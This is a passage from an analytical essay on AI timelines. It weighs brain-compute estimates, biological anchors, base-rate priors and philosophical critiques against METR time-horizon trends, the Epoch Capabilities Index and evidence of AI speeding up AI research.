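Humans appeared after roughly 80% of Earth's habitable period. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, only about 21% of the planets that succeeded would do so that early (0.8⁷). With 20 steps, the share falls to about 1%. Earth's history is therefore evidence against dozens of hard steps, though it can't show how hard any single step was. Shulman and Bostrom also infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

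The selection effect weakens evolution as evidence that general intelligence is easy to produce, but not as evidence that it is possible, because a single success proves that. The effect also matters less if the luck came early in evolution. It makes no difference to AI whether cells were a fluke, because engineers with computers don't have to reinvent them. Luck seriously undermines the argument from evolution only if it was needed to produce the design of the brain.

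### The computing power of a brain

If we knew how much computing a brain does, we could at least check whether our machines are powerful enough. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and estimated this in several ways. His preferred method counts signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and he thinks each neuron most plausibly fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thinks this range would probably also cover the computing the brain does to learn.

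Carlsmith checked this against the retina, the layer of the eye that first processes images. Moravec had estimated the computing needed to detect edges and motion, and scaling that up to a whole brain gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵. But the retina does much more than that, and scaling up from neural networks that predict its actual output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats this higher range as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

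Joe Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These figures estimate how much computation would be sufficient, so the minimum could be lower. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build a bridge, though someone might know how to build one with fewer.

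In 2020 a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ operations per second, so ten of them might have matched a brain's computing power. Running a human-level program may therefore have been affordable for years. Carlsmith stresses that creating or training such a program is a substantial further challenge.

A crude estimate of the training needed for general intelligence is the computation a human brain does in its first thirty years. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so assuming 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total is about 10²⁴ operations. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some twenty times more. Developers had therefore passed the brain's total by 2023 without building a system that people agreed was AGI.

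That result counts against the prediction of general AI at 10²⁴ operations, but it doesn't refute the whole approach. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, the lifetime total becomes 10²⁶, more than GPT-4 used. A baby's brain also starts with a structure shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas a network starts from random numbers. GPT-4 also learned mostly by predicting text, which is not how children learn.

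### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built a forecast on these ideas in 2020. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, she treated computing power as the main bottleneck and estimated when training a transformative system would become affordable. She defined a transformative system as one with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, not as one that can do everything a person can.

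Cotra didn't know how much training such a system would need, so she spread her confidence over six biological comparisons, or anchors.

| Anchor | What it takes as the guide | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computing a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
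| Long-horizon network | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computing done by all animals' nervous systems throughout evolution | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low. For the three network anchors, the training cost is roughly

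C = F × H × D

where F is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, H is the length of experience it needs before it gets useful feedback, and D is the number of such pieces of feedback. Learning to finish a sentence has a short horizon. Learning to run a company might have one of several years, and a horizon a thousand times longer makes training a thousand times more expensive.

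The estimates range from about 10²⁴ for the bare lifetime figure to about 10⁴¹ for the evolution anchor. Even for the lifetime anchor, Cotra used a median of about 10²⁸ as of 2020, because she expected engineers' designs to be much less efficient than the brain. GPT-4 was about 500 times below that median, so her estimates gave little reason to expect it to be transformative.

To get dates, she combined these requirements with forecasts of cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Her median was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036, partly because she had come to think systems could be transformative if they only automated AI research, and partly because short training horizons looked more plausible. In a published discussion in late 2023, she gave a median of 13 years until machines could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely,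 an even narrower milestone.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can by itself move Cotra's forecast by decades. For her lifetime and short-horizon anchors, she assumed that the computing needed would halve about every three years, up to a limit. Measurements of image recognition had found halving about every 16 months. Over 30 years, the slower rate reduces the requirement about a thousandfold and the faster one about six millionfold, if neither reaches a limit. She had reason to choose a cautious rate, because researchers can improve quickly at a task they can already measure, and nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative system.

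Critics also doubt the top of the range. Ahuja and Schmidt, who reviewed the evolution anchor in 2023, describe the whole framework as an estimate for the architectures and algorithms of 2020. The evolution anchor is not a safe upper limit on the computation required, though people sometimes treat it as one on the grounds that repeating evolution would surely work. It counts the animals' brains but leaves out their environment, which a computer would also have to simulate in some form. The selection effect is a further problem, since evolution might need attempts on many planets to produce intelligence.

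Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the method altogether. As *Bio Anchors* paraphrases him, people keep producing biologically inspired estimates that put AGI about 30 years away, and someone will publish another one two years before the end of the world. He objects that the amount of computing in a brain has no known connection to the amount needed by a quite different AI method that nobody has invented yet. His objection seems right about any precise date. The anchors are more useful for showing that reasonable people could put the requirement anywhere from already affordable to far out of reach this century.

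### Arguing from the length of the search

Someone who distrusts all of this can ignore the brain and consider only how long people have tried. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician, is a standard way to turn a run of failures into a probability. Suppose that each year has the same chance p of producing general AI, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally plausible. The probability of n failures in a row, averaged over all those values of p, is

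∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

For n + m failures it is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of m more failures after n have happened, and subtracting that from 1 gives the probability of success:

P(success within m years) = m / (n + m + 1)

Researchers did not achieve general intelligence in the 70 years from the Dartmouth conference of 1956 to 2026. If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 50/121, or 41%, that they will achieve it in the next 50 years.

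The figure looks precise, but it depends on when the search began.

| Start of the search | Unit of trial | Failures so far | Trials by 2076 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the Dartmouth conference | Year | 70 | 50 | 41% |
| 1943, the first mathematical model of a neural network | Year | 83 | 50 | 37% |
| 2012, when deep learning took off | Year | 14 | 50 | 77% |
| 1956 | Decade | 7 | 5 | 38% |

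The rule's estimate changes little if time is counted in decades instead of years, but it rises a great deal if research effort is counted instead of time. If the amount of AI research has grown by 4% a year since 1956 and keeps doing so, the next 50 years will contain about 6.5 times as much research as the past 70. With effort divided into small units, the rule then gives a probability of about 87%. Growth in computing would raise the figure further.

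The rule's sensitivity to these choices is a smaller defect than the 50% chance of success it gives the first trial before there is any evidence. Using years as the unit, the Dartmouth organisers would have calculated a 50% chance of general AI within the first year and only a 1 in 71 chance of reaching 2026 without it. Using months, they would have calculated a 50% chance within the first month.

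In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) replaces the starting assumption with a more sensible prior, which is the probability given to an event before considering the specific evidence. Epoch AI's visual guide explains that his model still assumes repeated trials with a constant but unknown chance of success. However, he estimates the probability of success on the first trial from other cases, such as how often ambitious research fields have reached their goals. His central estimate of this probability is about 1 in 300 per year, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

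In the simplest version, if the first-trial probability is 1/(b + 1), the formula becomes

P(success within m years) = m / (b + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where b = 1. With Davidson's central value of b = 299, the same 70 years of failure give a probability of 50/419, or 12%, for the next 50 years. His range is about 4% to 23%.

Davidson also counts trials in researcher-years and in computing, which raises the probability of AGI because both have grown. Taking these together, he gives a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036, with other plausible choices giving 1% to 18%. His *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. His central estimate for the 50-year window, which ends in 2076, therefore can't be above 20%. However, his definition of AGI is demanding and close to the labour threshold, since it requires programs that do virtually any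 cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

These numbers are meant to exclude everything AI systems have done, so a forecaster who starts from them then has to adjust for that evidence. Suppose she starts at 12% and thinks that systems as capable as those of 2026 were ten times as likely to appear in a world that gets general AI by 2076 as in one that doesn't. Her odds rise from 12:88 to 120:88, which is a probability of about 58%. Most of the work of forecasting is choosing this factor well, and the ten used here is invented.

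### Bodies, tacit knowledge and complex systems

One of the oldest serious arguments against general AI comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, mainly in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought that human skill rests on know-how that people can't write down as rules. A driver brakes at the right moment without consulting a list of rules, and any such list would need further rules about when to apply it. In his view, people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and a familiar world in which some things already matter to them.

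Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he criticised, which worked from explicit facts and rules. His argument is much weaker against neural networks, because they learn grammar and tone of voice from examples instead of being given rules, and they pick up much that no linguist has written down. Dreyfus later took neural networks more seriously, but he doubted that a network without human needs and a human body would generalise in the ways people do. His argument therefore counts against rule-based programs, and to some extent against systems without bodies, but it doesn't rule out general intelligence in every machine.

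The philosopher of science Ragnar Fjelland revived the argument in 2020 in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized*. He holds that computers aren't in the world, and that in principle they can't acquire human-like intelligence without growing up, belonging to a culture and acting. But this would rule out all machines only if no robot could ever act in the world and learn from people, which he doesn't prove. The RT-2 experiments, in which a robot used knowledge from the web to handle unfamiliar objects, also show that a machine can apply secondhand knowledge through a body.

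The three thresholds depend on embodiment to very different degrees. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis without having a body, so some demanding kinds of thought don't require one. But household robots struggle with the kind of unspoken bodily skill that Dreyfus described, so his argument supports longer forecasts for physical work than for office work.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue that the mind is a complex system like the weather, but harder to model because its parts and their interactions keep changing and its behaviour depends on its whole history. They claim that no mathematical model can adequately predict such a system and that computers can only run mathematical models, so they conclude that no computer can match human intelligence. If the argument were sound, it would rule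 out human-level intelligence in any digital computer, whatever its program and however it learned.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is weakest where it moves from saying that a mind can't be predicted to saying that its abilities can't be matched. Nobody can predict exactly what a particular accountant will say tomorrow, but a machine can do her work without that prediction, just as an aeroplane can fly without modelling a bird. Landgrebe and Smith also argued, a few months before ChatGPT came out, that machines would never master human conversation. They can reply that chatbots still haven't mastered it, but chatbots have come much further than anyone would expect if mastery were mathematically impossible.

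### A proof that human-like AI can't be learned

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a more precise argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a human-level program is possible in principle. But they argue that no one could find such a program by learning from human data in a realistic amount of time, and conclude that AI built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

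They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method, present or future. She receives samples of situations s and the behaviour b with which people respond, drawn from a distribution 𝒟. She must find a program A, no longer than K, that behaves acceptably a little more often than random guessing would:

Pr[A(s) is acceptable] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |B_s| is the number that people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Her method needs only a similarly small chance of success.

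The proof connects this task to a known hard problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem you receive examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown that the problem is intractable, meaning that the work grows out of all proportion as the examples get longer. (Like most such results, this relies on the widely held belief that a large class of problems has no fast solution.)

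Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the program it produced on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the examples would contain a pattern, and if repeated attempts all failed, they probably would not. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts the fact that the problem is intractable, so no fast method exists.

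Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in a change in the meaning of 𝒟. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce 𝒟 as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows it to be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The method therefore has to work on the artificial data of Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues themselves say has no special connection to human thought. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on that data, so there would be no contradiction.

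Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it were sound, would also rule out things machines can already do. If we replace human behaviour with sorting photographs into categories, the same steps prove that this task is intractable, although neural networks have done it successfully on a standard collection since 2012. The steps would even prove that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones. The theorem establishes only that no fast method can learn every possible pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

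Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, and people's sentences mostly follow grammar. A learning method can have built-in tendencies that suit such structure, which is how certain networks came to be good at natural images. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that it, or some interesting part of it, is among the unlearnable patterns. Encryption doesn't show a gap between people and machines, because although people can carry it out by hand, they can't learn to predict the output without the secret key either.

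Guerzhoy's reply reopens the question of whether human behaviour can be learned, though he doesn't claim to have proved that it can. In 2026 *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* still treated the theorem as established and predicted that the sun would die before machine learning produced AGI. Even a repaired theorem would leave some routes to general AI open, because it concerns imitating people. AlphaZero learned chess without human examples and doesn't play like a human. All three thresholds for general AI depend on whether a machine can do the tasks, so a machine could meet them without doing the tasks the way humans do.

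### What present methods may lack

More moderate critics think general AI is possible but that current systems lack something necessary for it. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, most respondents doubted that scaling up existing approaches would be enough.

Yann LeCun thinks AI needs a world model, an internal model that a system uses to predict what will happen if it acts. He argues that a child learns that unsupported objects fall by watching the world, and that predicting the next word is a poor substitute for this. In 2022 he proposed networks that predict an abstract summary of what comes next, leaving out details such as the movement of every leaf. Meta tested the idea with V-JEPA 2, released in 2025. It trained the model on over a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan how a robot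 arm should pick up and move unfamiliar objects in rooms that were not in its training data.

In January 2026 Google gave subscribers access to Genie, a model that generates worlds users can walk around in for up to a minute at a time. A model that keeps a street looking consistent for a minute has learned something about how scenes behave, but it is still far from predicting what will happen to a wedding if the caterer cancels. World models have clearly improved at simulating the physical world for short periods. It is hard to tell how much large language models already capture of how the rest of the world works.

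Gary Marcus wants AI systems to supplement neural networks with explicit, reliable records of facts and to reason about those facts with symbols, as older AI programs did. The 2026 Riemann proof gives his view some support, because it combined a neural network, Claude, with a symbolic checker, Lean. But such combinations work where somebody has already expressed the subject in formal terms, and no one has done this for most of what a manager or a nurse needs to know.

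Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, lists continual learning, longer-term planning and consistency among the abilities that current AI lacks. A language model's parameters normally stop changing once training ends, so it doesn't learn from its work as a new employee would. Further training on new material can also damage what the network learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Late in 2025, Google researchers proposed Nested Learning, a design in which parts of a network update at different speeds so that new knowledge disturbs old knowledge less. They tested it on models much smaller than commercial ones.

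Companies have so far had more success working around the problem than solving it. GPT-6 Astra got its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning. This is an advance on GPT-5, which scored zero for durable memory, at least within one long task. Good notes may be enough for many jobs, but they won't be for others, because a person who practises a skill gets better at it without rereading anything, and notes that accumulate for years become slow to search and easy to misread.

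LeCun, Marcus and Hassabis all expect machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually, so their criticisms are mainly about how far present systems are from it. If they are right, the forecast for 2076 depends on how long it takes to invent the missing parts. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates only from 2017, and 50 years could bring several more inventions of similar importance. But researchers described catastrophic forgetting in 1989 and still haven't solved it.

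## Extrapolating measured trends

A forecaster can also measure how fast AI systems are improving and extrapolate the trend, without assuming how general AI would work. This requires a scale that models don't max out. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, went from near zero to near 100% in six months, which left little room to measure further improvement. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that successive benchmarks can't be joined into one long trend, because each measures something different. The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index are two attempts to solve these problems.

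### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, which puts 30-second and eight-hour tasks on the same scale. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures this. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4)). Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

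An AI system then attempts each task, usually six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and β is how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 2^(1.39/β), which is about a quarter of h if β is 0.7. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

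The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI system works on it. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A model doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

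The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The middle three figures are the rounded values from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

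From 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is just over eight doublings in three years, or one about every four and a half months.

### Three doubling times

Published estimates of the doubling time differ by more than a factor of two. METR's first paper, in March 2025, put it at about seven months since 2019, but noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) removed some tasks and added longer ones, and its estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Much of that change came from new estimates for models it had already measured. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that two of them settled on 4 and 4.5 months.

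The time-horizon scale may have exaggerated some of the growth. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model's horizon can go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could explain part of the rapid growth after GPT-4, but not the growth after o1, which had already passed the flat stretch. The horizon rose from o1's 40 minutes to 16 hours in about 15 months, doubling about every three months.

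METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for these models. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and the best models had started to solve the hardest ones. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

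In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

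### From two days' work to a year's

Suppose a system counts as general if it can do tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings.

| Time per doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 28 months |
| 7 months | 4 years |
| 5 years | 35 years |
| 4 months for the first, then twice as long each time | 42 years |

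All four fall within the 50-year window. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven years, about a twentieth of the recent pace, it would reach a working year around 2076.

A slowdown could still be severe enough to make the forecast wrong. If each doubling took two and a half times as long as the last, seven doublings would take about 135 years. The data can't rule this out. METR has seen no sign of growth slowing, but it notes that a curve which eventually levels off looks exponential at first, and that small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

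### Whether software tasks stand for the rest

The bigger weakness is the assumption that a system with a 2,000-hour horizon on METR's tasks would be general. Those tasks mostly concern software and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that such tasks are unrealistic and that the sample of people METR timed was too small and biased. He cites METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, including that they involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with and that few of them penalize mistakes.

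METR concedes much of this. The people it times know as little about a project as a new employee would, so an experienced colleague would finish sooner. In its original paper, METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and in follow-up work it found that they did much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

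A low starting point alone would not put general AI beyond 2076. If AI's horizon on some kind of work is a thousand times shorter than on software, it is ten doublings behind, which is 40 months at the recent pace. METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields it studied. The forecast fails if the horizon doesn't grow on some necessary kind of work, because progress in software then can't be used to predict when machines will manage it. Physical work may be like this. AI systems can do two-day programming tasks, but no robot on sale can reliably clear a kitchen unaided, a job that takes a person 20 minutes.

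### What the laboratories' own records show

OpenAI and Google have published success rates for AI agents on real research tasks inside their companies. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. By his calculation, estimates based on METR's trend are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

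OpenAI's figures give a better impression for longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. We can draw METR's type of curve through the two rates for each month, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time per doubling |
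|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The curve suggests that Naam and METR could both be right about the pace, though a curve through two points is crude, especially when it extends to tasks much shorter than two hours. The length of task that agents complete half the time grew almost as fast as on METR's tests, while the length they complete reliably hardly grew. One possible reason is that agents fail at certain kinds of work regardless of length. At OpenAI, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

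Naam is clearly right about the level. A 50% horizon of about two hours is far below 16 hours, and an employer who can't easily check the work needs much more than 50% reliability. This matters a great deal for forecasts about 2030 but much less for forecasts about 2076, because going from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours takes about 13 doublings, or about 20 years at 19 months per doubling.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

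The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It assumes that model m's score on benchmark b is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−a_b(C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the published scores. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as other models connect them, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never met.

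The leading score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, faster than before. Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon on METR's tasks. By that rule, 15 points a year would mean three doublings, or one every four months. This matches the recent pace of METR's trend, but it is weaker confirmation than it seems because most of the benchmarks in the index, like METR's tasks, use problems that a program can mark.

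No score on the index means "human level". The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and difficulty score wouldn't change its results. Epoch AI therefore had to choose a scale, and did so by giving two existing models fixed scores. Testing people on the same benchmarks wouldn't solve the problem, because a single number can't adequately describe someone like a lawyer who might beat every model at one task and score zero on advanced mathematics. Like any common factor, the index also can't detect an ability that all models lack. A forecaster can use it to predict that the best model of 2028 will score about 30 points more than the best model of 2026, but not to predict when models will reach human level.

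### What drives the trends and could end them

Companies spend more on AI each year, chips give more computing per dollar, and better algorithms get more out of the same computing. Forecasters multiply these together into a quantity called effective compute. Suppose, in round numbers, that spending triples each year, computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Effective compute then grows by a factor of

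3 × 1.4 × 3 = 12.6 per year

If spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow by a factor of 4.2 instead of 12.6. Assuming that each doubling of the time horizon takes the same multiple of effective compute, the pace of doubling would fall to log 4.2 / log 12.6, or 57% of what it was. A doubling time of four months would become seven months. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

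Spending can't triple every year for long. An industry that started at $500 billion a year would pass the output of the world economy, somewhat over $100 trillion, within five years. Other limits could take effect sooner. Power plants and grid connections take years to build, and only a few factories make the most advanced chips. The supply of human-written text is also finite. Developers can replace some of it by training models on problems with checkable answers, but those are mostly in mathematics and programming, where models are already strongest.

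The growth of reinforcement learning may have given progress a temporary boost. When it used only a small share of training compute, companies could greatly increase it at little extra cost. A tenfold increase raises the total training budget by 9% if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the budget, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January update, therefore predicts that the fast trend will end in 2026 or 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has made a similar argument about reinforcement learning, expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

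One reply to Ord is that slower progress could still be fast. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown tenfold a year since. At threefold a year, seven doublings take less than four and a half years. Another reply is that developers may find new sources of improvement. By late 2026 Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That is some evidence against an early slowdown, though one company's results over a year don't show what will happen after 2027.

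People could also slow AI development on purpose. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Amodei has since proposed legislation in a second essay, which thezvi covered in December. A pause of a few years would hardly affect a forecast for 2076, but a lasting international ban could make all the trends in this section irrelevant to it.

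### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress could also get faster if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Whether such a process would sustain itself depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that doubling its ability doubles the research effort. Suppose also that each doubling needs r times as much effort as the one before. Each doubling then takes r/2 times as long as the last. If r is 3, each takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down. If r is 1.5, each takes three-quarters as long. If the first takes a year, the whole endless series takes only

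1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 4 years

Forecasters call runaway progress, in which AI does all the research that improves AI, an intelligence explosion. Such progress would run into some limit, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. The feedback is weaker as long as people do part of the research, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues found that it was not yet self-sustaining.

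The most direct evidence since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Growth on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index rose from about 15 to about 29 points a year, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. If growth is 1.9 times its old rate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised growth to about 1.7 times the old rate.

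There are good reasons to treat that number cautiously. Other assumptions about benchmark difficulty give a speed-up from 1.1 to 2.9, according to 凤凰网. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Naam attributes much of the company's acceleration to catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

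Speeding up individual work also doesn't speed up a whole company by as much. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence and estimated a factor of two for the company as a whole. People still choose most of the research directions and use AI mainly as an assistant.

A separate METR experiment measured what AI agents could discover for a given amount of money. Volunteers had spent two years finding ways to train a small language model faster, and METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took about $2,500 worth of their labour. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to continue the work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and that two older models made no real progress.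 The agents were better value than people only on budgets of at most about $3,300. Newer models may do better, but these results fall far short of a self-sustaining process.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project built a model that combines a measured trend with this feedback. The model estimates how much effective compute AI needs to reach a milestone and projects when developers will have that much, taking into account how AI speeds up the research along the way. The first milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

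The original version used METR's time horizons to locate that milestone, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone brings the milestone about six months closer if the horizon doubles every four months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged this weakness and added forecasts based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

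METR's report on Anthropic then led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to bring their forecast forward considerably. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November, all of them thought it likely in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such a system would roughly meet the labour threshold for cognitive work if it were cheap enough.

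The group's simplest projections put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027, but only after the forecasters discarded all its simulated futures except those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large, so the February date comes from a small and unusual part of the model's predictions. If the model missed the speed-up because its structure is wrong, discarding most of the simulations won't fix the structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion.

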